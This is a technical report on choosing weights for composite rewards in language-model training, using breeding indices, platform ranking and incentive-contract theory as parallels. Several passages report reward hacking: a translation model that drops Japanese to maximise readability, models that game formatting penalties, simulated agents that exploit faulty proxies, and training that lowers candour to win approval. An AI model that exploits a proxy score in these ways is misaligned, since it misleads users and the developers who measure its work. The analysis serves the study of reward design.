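- The average of V must rise in a straight line with each score, as it does under a joint normal distribution. Hazel cites formulas showing that a properly weighted index beats selecting for one trait at a time, or setting a separate minimum for each trait. If one property is a prerequisite for the rest, a minimum may do better.
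- P and c must be correct, and must describe answers to the same prompt.
- The covariances must stay the same as optimisation proceeds, which real scores don't guarantee.
- The optimiser must favour each answer only through its own scores. Gradient training doesn't, so weights that are right for best-of-n may be wrong for reinforcement learning on the same scores.

Breeders found similar weaknesses when they used the index. Lin (1978) groups its limitations under four headings, including sampling error in estimating the covariances and changes in the covariances caused by selection.

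### Ranking links on Facebook

Social media companies also rank content by weighted sums. A leaked TikTok document describes a score that adds predicted likes, comments, playing time and plays, each with its own weight. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) ask how a platform should set such weights when users' behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they value on reflection.

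Their model has one user and two items, one of which the user values more. For each kind of behaviour, such as a click or a like, the platform predicts how likely the user is to respond to each item. A behaviour's *value-faithfulness*, VF, is the average amount by which its prediction is higher for the better item. Each prediction also has some random error. The researchers choose the weights that are most likely to put the better item first:

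w ∝ Σ⁻¹ VF

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the prediction errors. The model treats errors for different behaviours as independent, so each behaviour's weight is its value-faithfulness divided by its error variance. If likes and shares are equally faithful but predictions of shares have three times the error variance, likes should get three times the weight. The best weight for a very faithful behaviour can be low if the behaviour is so rare that the platform can't predict it well.

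This is the form of Fisher's discriminant function, so Milli and colleagues' result is close to Smith's starting point. The main difference is that Σ contains only prediction error, whereas P contains all the variation in the scores. This matters in the simulations in their appendix. The formula closely matched the best-performing weights when every valued item drew the same average response, but clearly differed from them when valued items varied in how many clicks and recommendations they drew. With the second simulation's settings, the formula gives clicks 87% of the total weight, or about 73% if we count the differences between items as noise.

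Milli and colleagues then let the producers of the two items respond to the weights. A producer can spend effort on raising the predicted behaviours without improving the item, for instance by writing a misleading headline. Some behaviours take more effort to manipulate than others. In equilibrium both producers spend the same effort and their efforts cancel out, so the weights that are best for the user don't change. The producers' effort is wasted, however, so the weights that are best for them favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate.

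The cancellation requires that both producers have the same costs and that effort adds nothing to quality. The researchers note the second condition. A developer training a language model can't assume similar conditions. Training selects answers that exploit a weakness in a score over answers that don't.

To apply the formula, the researchers used data on about 70 million web links shared publicly on Facebook between 2017 and 2022. Users could respond to a post with a like or one of five emoji reactions: love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. The researchers assumed that a "love" reaction has a value of one and that the value of any other reaction equals its correlation with "love". They estimated the prediction error for each reaction by repeatedly resampling the data. For each month of 2017, they computed weights and used them to rank the following month's links that had at least 100,000 views.

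They compared these rankings with two others, one based on value-faithfulness alone, ignoring noise, and one based on Facebook's relative weights for the six reactions, which counted an emoji five times as much as a like. The weights that allowed for noise gave the most value. They were highest for "love" and "wow", while the weights that ignored noise were highest for "love" and "like".

The noise-adjusted ranking also contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and more links from high-quality sites than either alternative. The weights targeted neither of these unmeasured properties, which improved because they happened to have the right covariance with the new score. The formula didn't predict this, and on another platform the same properties could get worse. If a platform values accuracy, it should include accuracy in V and estimate how each reaction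 varies with it.

The gain in value is also less certain than the number of links suggests, because the researchers defined value by a reaction and never asked users what they valued. They ranked past links without showing anyone the rankings, so we can't tell from the analysis how users or publishers would have responded.

### Paying for measured work

Economists have studied a similar problem in setting pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure.

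In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The best rate of pay per unit of test performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on basic skills and on thinking. The C terms are second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking falls when effort on basic skills rises by one unit. In the denominator, r is the teacher's risk aversion and σ² is the error variance of the test.

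The numerator has the same structure as the best weight on approval. It is the value of the measured activity minus the value of the unmeasured activity multiplied by how much of the unmeasured activity is lost. If the two kinds of teaching are equally valuable, the numerator is half of B₁ when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and the best rate is negative when the ratio is above 1, as the best weight on approval could be. When teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises, as accuracy's weight did.

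However, the two trade-offs have different causes. A teacher shifts effort between tasks because effort is a burden, while best-of-n changes candour because it selects from candid and less candid answers that already exist in certain proportions.

Sometimes the best contract has no incentive at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home builder who must finish on time and pay attention to detail, when the client can measure only punctuality. They assume that the job is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the builder to put all his effort into it, so a fixed wage is better, even if he doesn't mind risk. The result also assumes that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that effort as the client asks. The closest equivalent for a language model is to leave the reference policy unchanged, which is sensible only if it already behaves tolerably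 well.

As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms. Many of these firms employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent representatives in others. Difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of employing staff. That fits the theory, in which employees have weaker incentives than independent sellers. It supports the pay formula only indirectly, because Anderson and Schmittlein studied who employed the sellers, not how strong their incentives should be.

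Later work separates the direction of an incentive from its strength. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, one for how far it distorts effort and one for how much risk it imposes. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, connects this with an earlier formula by Feltham and Xie (1994). Let d_i be the value of activity i to the employer and y_i the credit that the measure gives for it. If every activity is equally costly and none affects the cost of another, the best strength of incentive is

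s = Σ d_i y_i / (Σ y_i² + rσ²)

Suppose a measure gives equal credit for three activities, two of which are equally valuable and the third worthless. If risk is no concern, the best incentive strength is 2/3. If the third activity instead does as much harm as each of the others does good, the best strength falls to 1/3. In that case, the total gain at full strength, after subtracting the cost of effort, is negative, so the employer and the worker together would be better off with no incentive than with a full-strength one.

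If d and y are drawn as arrows, Baker measures their alignment by the cosine of the angle between them. When risk doesn't matter, the square of that cosine is the share of the best possible gain that the performance measure can achieve. In the example with a harmful activity, the share is 1/9.

Budde shows that the angle can mislead when doing one activity makes another easier or harder. In his example the employer values only one of two activities, but doing either makes the other easier. One measure tracks the valuable activity alone. A second gives equal credit for both and has twice the error variance. The second measure can achieve three quarters of the possible gain, rather than the half implied by the cosine, because even a perfectly aligned worker would do some of both. For a worker who strongly dislikes risk, the employer does better with the second measure. The resulting behaviour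 has to match the objective, but the measure itself can look quite different.

The conclusion about strength also holds for KL-penalised training. Suppose the developer counts β times the divergence as a real loss, perhaps because the reference policy has good qualities that she can't list. With normal distributions, this loss grows with the square of the selection pressure, while V grows in proportion to the pressure. The best pressure is then proportional to the correlation between the composite reward and V. That correlation is 0.93 for the best weights, 0.85 for equal weights and 0.72 if approval gets twice the weight of accuracy. In that last case, she should apply about 22% less pressure than with the best weights.

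The economists' risk term has no direct counterpart here, because a model doesn't need compensation for uncertain rewards. Noise in a score still matters, because it enters P and lowers P's correlation with V.

### What the designer has to find out

Hazel lists the constants a breeder needs to set the weights: each trait's relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability, and the traits' correlations and genetic correlations with each other. A developer using best-of-n can ignore inheritance, but she still needs to know how much she values each property, how the scores vary together, and how each score varies with the properties she doesn't measure.

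The first is easy to obtain by scoring a few thousand answers. Values are harder to set, because candour has no price. Even for breeders, who can start from the price of milk or wool, Lin lists setting economic values as a limitation of the index. The choice of values matters a lot here because approval and candour conflict, and van der Werf warns that the best outcome is much more sensitive to economic values when correlations are unfavourable. If the developer values candour half as much as accuracy, the best weights are about 1 to 1.8. If she values it one and a half times as much, they are about 1 to 8.7.

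To estimate the remaining covariances, someone has to rate answers for candour. In the running example, 100 accurately rated answers would be enough to estimate each weight to within about 0.14 of its true value, with 95% confidence. Milli and colleagues likewise suggest that platforms survey users about what they value and compare the replies with how those users behave.

The usual difficulty with learned rewards is knowing what to rate and whom to trust. People don't collect ratings of a property they haven't thought of, and in the opening case the developer's colleague noticed the change in candour only after training. Asking raters for an overall judgement of each answer doesn't solve this, because the approval score was trained to predict such judgements. If the raters' overall judgement is simply their approval, c becomes (1, 0.2), and the formula gives approval a weight of 1 and accuracy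 a weight of 0. Those weights would fit the raters' judgements perfectly but would be wrong for V.

The ratings also go out of date, because they describe answers from the reference policy and a trained model writes different ones. Milli and colleagues recomputed their weights every month, but they could use reactions that users supply anyway. A developer who wants to update her estimate for candour needs people to rate new answers.

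Partial knowledge still narrows the choice of weights. Milli and colleagues point out that if one behaviour is both less faithful and noisier than another, it should get less weight, whatever the exact figures. Suppose the developer knows only that, among equally accurate answers, the better-liked ones are less candid, and that among equally liked answers, the more accurate ones are more candid. She can tell from this that accuracy should get more weight than approval, though she can't calculate the ratio of 1 to 3.3.

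## Does a component's weight tell how much it counts?

A component's weight measures how much it counts only if all the components vary equally. In the running example they do, because approval and the fact-check score both have a variance of 1. Real scores come in whatever units their makers chose, and one that ranges from 0 to 100 will usually count for far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1, even if both have a weight of 1.

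The *effective weight* of a component is the share of the composite reward's variance that it supplies. If r_j is the component's score and w_j its weight, then

effective weight of j = w_j × Cov(r_j, I) / Var(I)

The composite reward I is the sum of the terms w_j × r_j, so the numerators add up to Cov(I, I) = Var(I), and the effective weights sum to one. Suppose two uncorrelated components each have a weight of 1 and have standard deviations of 1 and 3. The variance of the total is 1 + 9 = 10, so the first component contributes 10% of it and the second 90%. For them to count equally, the first component's weight would have to be three times the second's.

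By the drift formula, a component's effective weight is also the share of the gain in I that comes from it. This share can be negative. If the two scores above had a correlation of −0.5, the first would have an effective weight of −7%, and selection would lower that score even though its weight is positive.

In the running example, when approval has a weight of 2 and accuracy a weight of 1, approval accounts for 76% of the variation and accuracy for 24%. With the best weights, 0.48 for approval and 1.60 for accuracy, their shares are 12% and 88%.

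### Comparing answers within a group

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares answers to the same prompt, makes spread matter even more. It adds up the weighted components for each answer and computes

advantage = (I − mean of I in the group) / sd of I in the group

If every answer in the group passes the fact-check, or every answer fails it, the fact-check adds the same amount to every total, and subtracting the mean removes that amount. The fact-check then has no influence on that update, whatever its weight. A score can vary widely between prompts and still have no effective weight, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

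*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO in effect multiplies each weight by sd(r_j) / sd(I). Raising one weight changes sd(I), which rescales all the other components. Within a group, it rescales them by the same factor, so their ratios to each other don't change. But the factor differs between groups, so changing one weight also changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

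When a reward adds two scores, training can favour the one that varies more at the expense of the other. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and a readability score for Japanese text. In the run whose spreads they plot, readability consistently varied more than accuracy. With a Llama model, GRPO raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese.

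One of its English sentences scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation of the same passage, from a model trained with normalised scores, got 0.40 and 0.69. The English sentence has the higher plain sum, 1.56 to 1.09. Neither component directly measured which language the answer was in.

### When a score stops varying

Components reach their ceilings at different times. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare answers by writing out a panel discussion, and the model's score for following the required format levelled off after about 50 steps. In *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a reward for staying within a length limit reached its maximum in about 100 steps of mathematics training, while correctness dipped.

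As one score stops varying, its effective weight falls and the effective weights of the others rise. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps both weights at 1, and training makes answers more accurate until nearly all the answers to any one prompt pass the fact-check. The table shows what happens if the standard deviation of F shrinks and every correlation stays the same.

| Standard deviation of F | Effective weight of approval | Effective weight of accuracy | Candour drift per unit of pressure |
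|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 24% | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 7% | −0.28 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | −0.40 |

Candour rises a little at first. By the time F's spread has halved, candour is falling as fast as if the developer had doubled the weight on approval, even though the weights have not changed. Real correlations would probably change too, so the numbers are only illustrative. But a developer who checks only early in training could easily see candour improving and miss the later fall.

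GRPO makes the later stage worse because it divides by the standard deviation. As F stops varying, the totals differ less, and without this division the reward would have less effect on the update. The division rescales the remaining differences to a standard deviation of one, so small differences in approval still produce a full-sized update.

A component can also gain influence quickly. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to transcribe document pages. In one run, the formatting score became the largest influence on how answers ranked within the first ten steps. The table score lost half its influence, and the model got worse at tables.

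### Normalising each component first

One remedy is to put every component on the same scale before adding them, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed in 2025. Liu and colleagues' GDPO does this by subtracting the group's mean from each component and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. GDPO's further step is to rescale these sums across the whole batch of prompts.

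The table below gives invented scores for a group of four answers. Both components have a weight of 1. The last column leaves out the rescaling across the batch.

| Answer | Approval | Fact-check | Plain sum | GRPO advantage | Sum of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

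Under GRPO, answer 4 gets the largest boost even though it failed the fact-check. Approval has a standard deviation of 2.2, while the fact-check has a standard deviation of only 0.5 and an effective weight of −6%. After normalisation, each component has an effective weight of 50%, and answer 3, which is both popular and correct, gets the largest boost.

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO on different grounds. When there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers, and one answer fails both tests, GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, because it divides by the spread of the summed rewards. GDPO gives that answer twice as much advantage for passing both tests as for passing one.

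In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and correct format, and averaged the results over five runs. Accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% of answers were correctly formatted with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model scored 0% on format.

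The mathematics results are more mixed. On AIME, a set of competition problems, all three models tested did better with GDPO than with GRPO, but all three were less accurate than before training, by margins ranging from slight to clear. The length limit had reduced their accuracy, and the correctness reward did not fully make up for the loss.

Equal effective weights aren't necessarily good. In the running example they would be a mistake, because the best weights give accuracy 88% of the variation. Normalisation makes a weight mean the same thing whatever the score's units, but the developer still has to choose the weight.

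### Rare penalties

Normalisation can also give a component far too much influence. Suppose one answer in a group of twelve incurs a small penalty and the other eleven incur none. After normalisation, the penalised answer is 3.3 standard deviations below the mean. It would be just as far below if the penalty were a hundred times larger, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty.

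The reward used by Rangapur and colleagues has thirty-four components, twelve of them penalties that stay at zero unless something is wrong. One penalises excess formatting, because the formatting tests check only whether the right marks are present and a model could otherwise score well by styling every line. The researchers write that per-component normalisation "did not work for our reward". Under this normalisation, the model removed formatting to avoid the penalty, its formatting score collapsed and the overall score fell too.

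The researchers trained the final system with hand-tuned weights, one for each of sixteen groups of components. When a group's typical standard deviation among answers to the same page falls below 0.05, a safeguard reduces its weight in proportion, by at most 70%. GDPO does the opposite and amplifies scores that hardly vary. The researchers can exempt a group from the safeguard if its scores vary little because the model is stuck, rather than because it has mastered what the group measures.

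They also devised a gentler normalisation, which leaves out the penalties and sets a minimum for the standard deviation. On stored answers, it shifted influence from the penalties to the chart and table terms. They have not trained a model with it.

Their experience suggests checking how often each component is nonzero before normalising it. It doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' results, because most of the rewards in the GDPO experiments were ordinary scores for correctness, format or length. The way components are grouped can also change a weight. The group weights in the OCRia-1 reward must sum to one, and when the researchers moved the formula score into its own group, its effective weight fell to a quarter.

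### Adjusting the weights during training

Qian and colleagues adjust the weights during training. Their reward has four components, which score the correctness of the verdict and the quality, efficiency and format of the discussion. Each has a target, such as 0.95 for correctness. Every five steps, their AdaReward rule compares each component's average score with its target. A component below target gains weight in proportion to the gap, and one above target loses weight more slowly. Fixed bounds keep any component from dominating or disappearing.

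For example, correctness starts with a weight of 5. If its average score is 0.75, the gap is 0.2, and the target weight is 5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5.5. The weight then moves 70% of the way there, to 5.35.

The researchers tested fixed and adaptive weights under both GRPO and GDPO. They measured accuracy on two collections of paired answers, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Test and method | Fixed weights | Adaptive weights |
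|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, GRPO | 87.45% | 89.98% |
| RewardBench, GDPO | 89.74% | 91.33% |
| RM-Bench, GRPO | 83.98% | 85.64% |
| RM-Bench, GDPO | 84.98% | 87.54% |

Adaptive weights helped under both methods, by about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO. The rule hardly lowers the weight on format, because the target for format is 0.99 and the highest possible score is 1, so each update can cut the weight by at most 0.1%. The balance shifts because the lagging components gain weight.

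AdaReward adjusts weights using average scores and ignores how much answers to the same prompt differ. If every answer fails a component in the same way, that component's weight keeps growing up to its bound but has no effect, because the scores don't differ between answers. Rangapur and colleagues note that their own reweighting also can't produce a training signal on a chart page where all the answers fail alike. Adaptive weights also make drift harder to forecast, because the weights in the drift formula change during the run, and only in response to measured scores.

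### Does a larger weight steer the model?

Changing a component's weight can have little effect on the property it rewards. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on the length limit. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers to AIME problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly increased only at 0.25.

GDPO's normalisation may partly explain its insensitivity to the length weight. If one answer in sixteen is too long, its normalised length score is −3.9. If half the answers are correct, each correct answer has a normalised correctness score of +1. A correct but overlong answer therefore still has a negative total at a length weight of 0.5, and breaks even at about 0.25. But GRPO was similarly insensitive, so this can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to the length limit being much easier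 to satisfy than correctness. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, lowering its weight had a steadier effect.

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested larger weights directly. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automated metrics scored each diagram from 0 to 1 for syntax, readability and fidelity to a reference diagram. The training method compares answers within a group, as GRPO does. One reward weighted the three scores equally, and each of three other rewards gave one score three times the weight of each of the remaining two. The table shows results for models that had first learned from example diagrams.

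| Emphasised score | Llama, equal weights | Llama, triple weight | Qwen, equal weights | Qwen, triple weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
| Readability | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Fidelity | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

Only one of the six emphases worked as intended, raising Qwen's readability at the expense of its syntax. With triple weight on syntax, Llama came to produce similar diagrams that broke many of the rules. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the answers in a group differed too little on the emphasised score to give a reliable signal. In this report's terms, a score with 60% of the total weight can have a small effective weight, and noise can easily dominate a ranking that depends on small differences.

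The researchers recommend equal weights as the default, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the table. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only, and Llama with triple weight on fidelity produced 38 valid diagrams from 105 descriptions. The researchers also ran the equal-weight reward twice, with two implementations of the same formula. Llama's syntax score was 0.926 in one run and 0.869 in the other, so some differences between rewards could be chance.

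The results were different for models that had not first learned from examples. Five of the six emphases had a higher score on the emphasised quality than one equal-weight run, and three of the six had a higher score than the other. The collapse in Llama's syntax is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation between runs, but equal weights produced a nearly identical collapse, to 0.664, when Llama started without the examples. The experiments show that a larger weight doesn't guarantee improvement, but not that equal weights are generally better.

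### The scale of the whole reward

Doubling every weight leaves the rankings and effective weights unchanged, but it has the same effect as halving β, because the reward doubles while the KL penalty stays the same. If β is 1 and the distributions are normal, weights of 2 on approval and 1 on accuracy lower average candour by 0.3 standard deviations, and weights of 4 and 2 lower it by 0.6.

Changing a component's weight can also change the spread of the total, which makes a test of different weights harder to interpret. Suppose a developer raises the weight on approval from 1 to 2 and changes nothing else. Candour, which would have risen by 0.1, now falls by 0.3. Part of that change comes from the new balance between the components, and part from the larger spread of the total, whose standard deviation has grown from 1.55 to 2.41. If she had scaled the new total back to its old spread, candour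 would have fallen by only 0.19.

Under GRPO, doubling every weight has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. But that division also sets a separate scale for each prompt. If the total rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, a 0.1-point lead counts ten times as much on the second, while the KL coefficient β is the same for both. So the KL penalty restrains the policy less, relative to the raw reward, on prompts where the answers' total rewards hardly differ.

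The number of components can matter too. If four uncorrelated, normalised components each have a weight of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of a single component. Ichihara and colleagues' method does not rescale this sum, so going from one component to four weakens the KL penalty about as much as halving β would. GDPO avoids this by rescaling the sum across the batch.

Several of these systems keep a KL penalty. Rangapur and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.04 and Qian and colleagues set it to 0.08, while *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) combines a KL term with GDPO to train a search system. A developer can't safely copy a value of β without also copying the reward scaling. If her total rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and she doesn't normalise them, a β of 0.04 restrains her model about as strongly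 as a β of 0.4 would with normalised totals.

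## How costly are wrong weights?

Wrong weights often reduce the true objective only slightly but greatly reduce one of the properties it includes, compared with the best weights. In the running example, a developer who weights approval and accuracy equally still gets 92% of the best possible gain in V, but candour rises less than a fifth as much as it would under the best weights.

### The cost to V and the cost to candour

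Per unit of selection pressure, V rises by its correlation with the composite reward multiplied by its own standard deviation. The standard deviation of V doesn't depend on the weights, so it cancels when we compare one set of weights with the best set:

efficiency = corr(I, V) / corr(I*, V)

Here I* is the composite reward with the best weights. The equations that define those weights imply that any weighted sum of A and F has the same covariance with I* as with V. The efficiency therefore equals the correlation between I and I*. Wrong weights do little harm to V if the resulting reward scores answers much as I* does.

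| Weights (A : F) | Share of the best gain in V | Drift of candour per unit of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 : 1 (best) | 100% | +0.35 |
| 1 : 1 | 92% | +0.06 |
| 5 : 4 | 87% | 0 |
| 2 : 1 | 78% | −0.12 |
| 1 : 0 | 45% | −0.40 |

With weights of 2 and 1, the developer still gets more than three quarters of the gain in V, although candour is now falling. Much of the damage does not show up in V because a larger gain in approval offsets it. Compared with the best weights, equal weights lower the gain in candour by 0.28 and the gain in accuracy by 0.19, but they raise the gain in approval by 0.32, so V loses only 0.15 out of 1.76.

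A small error in the weights hardly lowers the gain in V, which is at its maximum at the best weights, but it changes candour roughly in proportion to the error, because candour isn't at its maximum there. Using weights of 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3.3 reduces the gain in V by 1% and the gain in candour by 28%. The direction of the error matters too. If the developer ignored approval and selected on accuracy alone, she would lose 4% of the gain in V, half as much as with equal weights, and candour would rise by 0.50.

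She can make up a small loss in V by choosing from more answers. The best of 23 answers under equal weights has about the same expected V as the best of 16 under the best weights. But candour would rise by only 0.12 standard deviations under equal weights, compared with 0.61 under the best weights.

Candour should be considered separately because the developer may be unsure how much she values it. V already includes candour at the value she chose, so if that value is right, the extra approval makes up for the missing candour. But if she later decides that candour matters twice as much as she had assumed, equal weights achieved only 76% of the best gain, not 92%, and weights of 2 and 1 only 57%. The benefit and the loss may also go to different people. A user may enjoy hearing that his plan is excellent, while his business partner suffers the consequences.

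### The case for equal weights

A long tradition of research suggests that people worry too much about weights. In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed that if many variables are positively correlated, almost any two sums of them with positive weights will be nearly the same. The variance of a weighted sum of ten variables has ten variance terms and ninety covariance terms, counting each pair in both orders. If the covariances are all positive, they dominate the total whatever the weights.

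Suppose ten components have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One developer adds them with equal weights, and another gives half of them three times the weight of the rest. The two totals have a correlation of 0.99.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights predict some outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, as well as possible, and "improper" if someone chose the weights in another way. Earlier research had found that proper models predict such outcomes better than clinicians' intuition. Dawes argued that improper models do too, and that equal weights are especially robust. Nobody has to estimate equal weights. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance, so equal weights often predict new cases better and seldom do much worse.

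How much this helps the developer depends on how many weights she has to estimate. In the running example she has two scores, which together predict candour fairly well. If she estimated the weights from 20 accurately rated answers, she would lose about 0.5% of the gain in V on average, compared with 8% for equal weights. The OCRia-1 reward has thirty-four components, and 20 ratings could not determine that many weights, so a simple rule would be a better starting point.

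Wilks's result also depends on the correlations being positive. The table takes two components with equal variances and compares their equally weighted sum with a sum weighted 3 to 1.

| Correlation between the components | Correlation between the two sums |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 |

When the components conflict, much of what they share cancels in an equally weighted sum, and the weights determine what is left. This can easily happen, because developers often add a second score because the first one rewards something they don't want.

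An unmeasured property can drift differently under two composite rewards even when the rewards are very highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the two drifts can differ by up to 0.14 standard deviations per unit of pressure, which is enough to turn a small rise into a small fall.

### Pigs and their prices

Breeders have good reason to ask how much errors in economic values matter, because feed and meat prices change and costs differ between farms. Improvements in an elite herd also take years to reach commercial farms, so breeders should ideally use future prices.

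In *The effect of errors in the economic weights* (1977), Vandepitte and Hazel tested how errors in the economic values affect a selection index for pigs. They calculated the index from deliberately wrong values and measured its efficiency with the same ratio of correlations as above. When one value was 50% too high or too low, the breeder lost between 0.16% and 0.90% of the possible gain, depending on the trait.

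They then added random errors to all the values at once, generating 100 sets of values for each size of error. The average loss was below 2.6% when the errors had a standard deviation of up to 50% of the true values, but about 15% when it was 100%. The loss probably jumped partly because errors that large give about one value in six the wrong sign. Reversing the sign of the value for feed efficiency alone eliminated 76% of the gain.

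Errors of 50% would have affected the breeder's estimate of his gain much more than the gain itself. Overvaluing feed efficiency by half would have led him to overestimate his total gain by 28%, and undervaluing it by half would have led him to underestimate the gain by 23%. A developer who reports progress using her own valuation of each property could be misled in the same way, even if her choice of weights did little harm.

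Vandepitte and Hazel caution against generalising from one set of pig traits, but the running example gives similar figures. If the developer undervalues candour by half but otherwise calculates the weights correctly, she loses 1.9% of the gain in V, and candour rises by 0.22 per unit of pressure. If she overvalues it by half, she loses 1.3%, and candour rises by 0.44. Equal weights also undervalue candour, because they are the best weights for someone who places no value on it.

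Brascamp's *Sensitivity of Overall Economic Gain and Correlated Responses to Variation in Economic Weights* gives evidence from a real breeding scheme, the Dutch national scheme for pigs, that the total can hide such differences. "False" economic weights had little effect on the economic response to selection, but the contributions of the individual traits to that response varied considerably.

### When the goals conflict

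Van der Werf gives a worked example in which a cattle breeder wants heavier calves that eat less. The genetic correlation between weight and feed intake is 0.5, so the two goals conflict. Van der Werf sets the value of a kilogram of weight at 1 and calculates the response to one round of selection for various values of feed.

Suppose the true value of a unit of feed is −8. The last column of this table, calculated from the breeder's responses, shows how much of the best possible gain he gets if he builds the index on a different value.

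| Assumed value of feed | Response in weight (kg) | Response in feed intake (kg per day) | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6.68 | +0.28 | 93% |
| −6 | 6.21 | +0.19 | 98% |
| −8 | 5.42 | +0.08 | 100% |
| −10 | 4.29 | −0.05 | 98% |
| −12 | 3.00 | −0.17 | 91% |

An error of a quarter in either direction reduces the gain by about 2%. But in one direction the calves get 6.21 kg heavier and eat more, while in the other they get 4.29 kg heavier and eat slightly less. An error of a half reduces the gain by 7–9%, far more than in the pig study. If the breeder doubled the value of feed to −16, he would lose about 29% of the gain, and the calves would hardly get heavier.

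The total is still fairly insensitive to moderate errors in the weights here, but the breeder can't use it to decide whether feed intake will rise or fall. Van der Werf describes a similar choice in Merino sheep, where realistic price changes can shift the best strategy from growing more wool of the same fineness to growing the same amount of finer wool. A developer whose raters dislike candour likewise can't use the total to decide whether candour will rise or fall.

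### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

All these calculations concern selection from a fixed population, or from the answers a model already writes. Reinforcement learning can also make rare behaviour common. Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic test of how much damage this can do. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and evaluated them on a true reward not used in training.

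To test whether more capable agents do more damage, the researchers varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. The table shows their results.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did the true reward drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
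| Traffic | Uses average velocity in place of commuting time | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Limited scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong measure | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong measure | No |
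| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Wrong measure | Yes |

One of the four misweightings lowered the true reward, while three of the four proxies that measured the wrong thing did. This fits the breeders' finding that moderate errors in weights do little harm, but the sample is tiny and the researchers invented the faults, so the counts are not evidence of how often such faults do harm in practice.

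The harmful misweighting was a penalty for lane changes that was too small, which let an agent raise its proxy reward by weaving through traffic more than the designer would accept. The true reward dropped suddenly as the networks grew. A plausible explanation is that small networks could not find manoeuvres that exploited the small penalty. If so, a developer could test a wrong weight on a small model, find no harm, and then use it on a larger model where it does harm.

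Pan and colleagues describe such a shift for the velocity proxy. An agent controls cars trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. Small networks let the cars merge, which slightly slows the traffic. Larger networks stop them on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never have to brake. Average velocity rises, but the average commute gets longer because the cars on the ramp are stuck.

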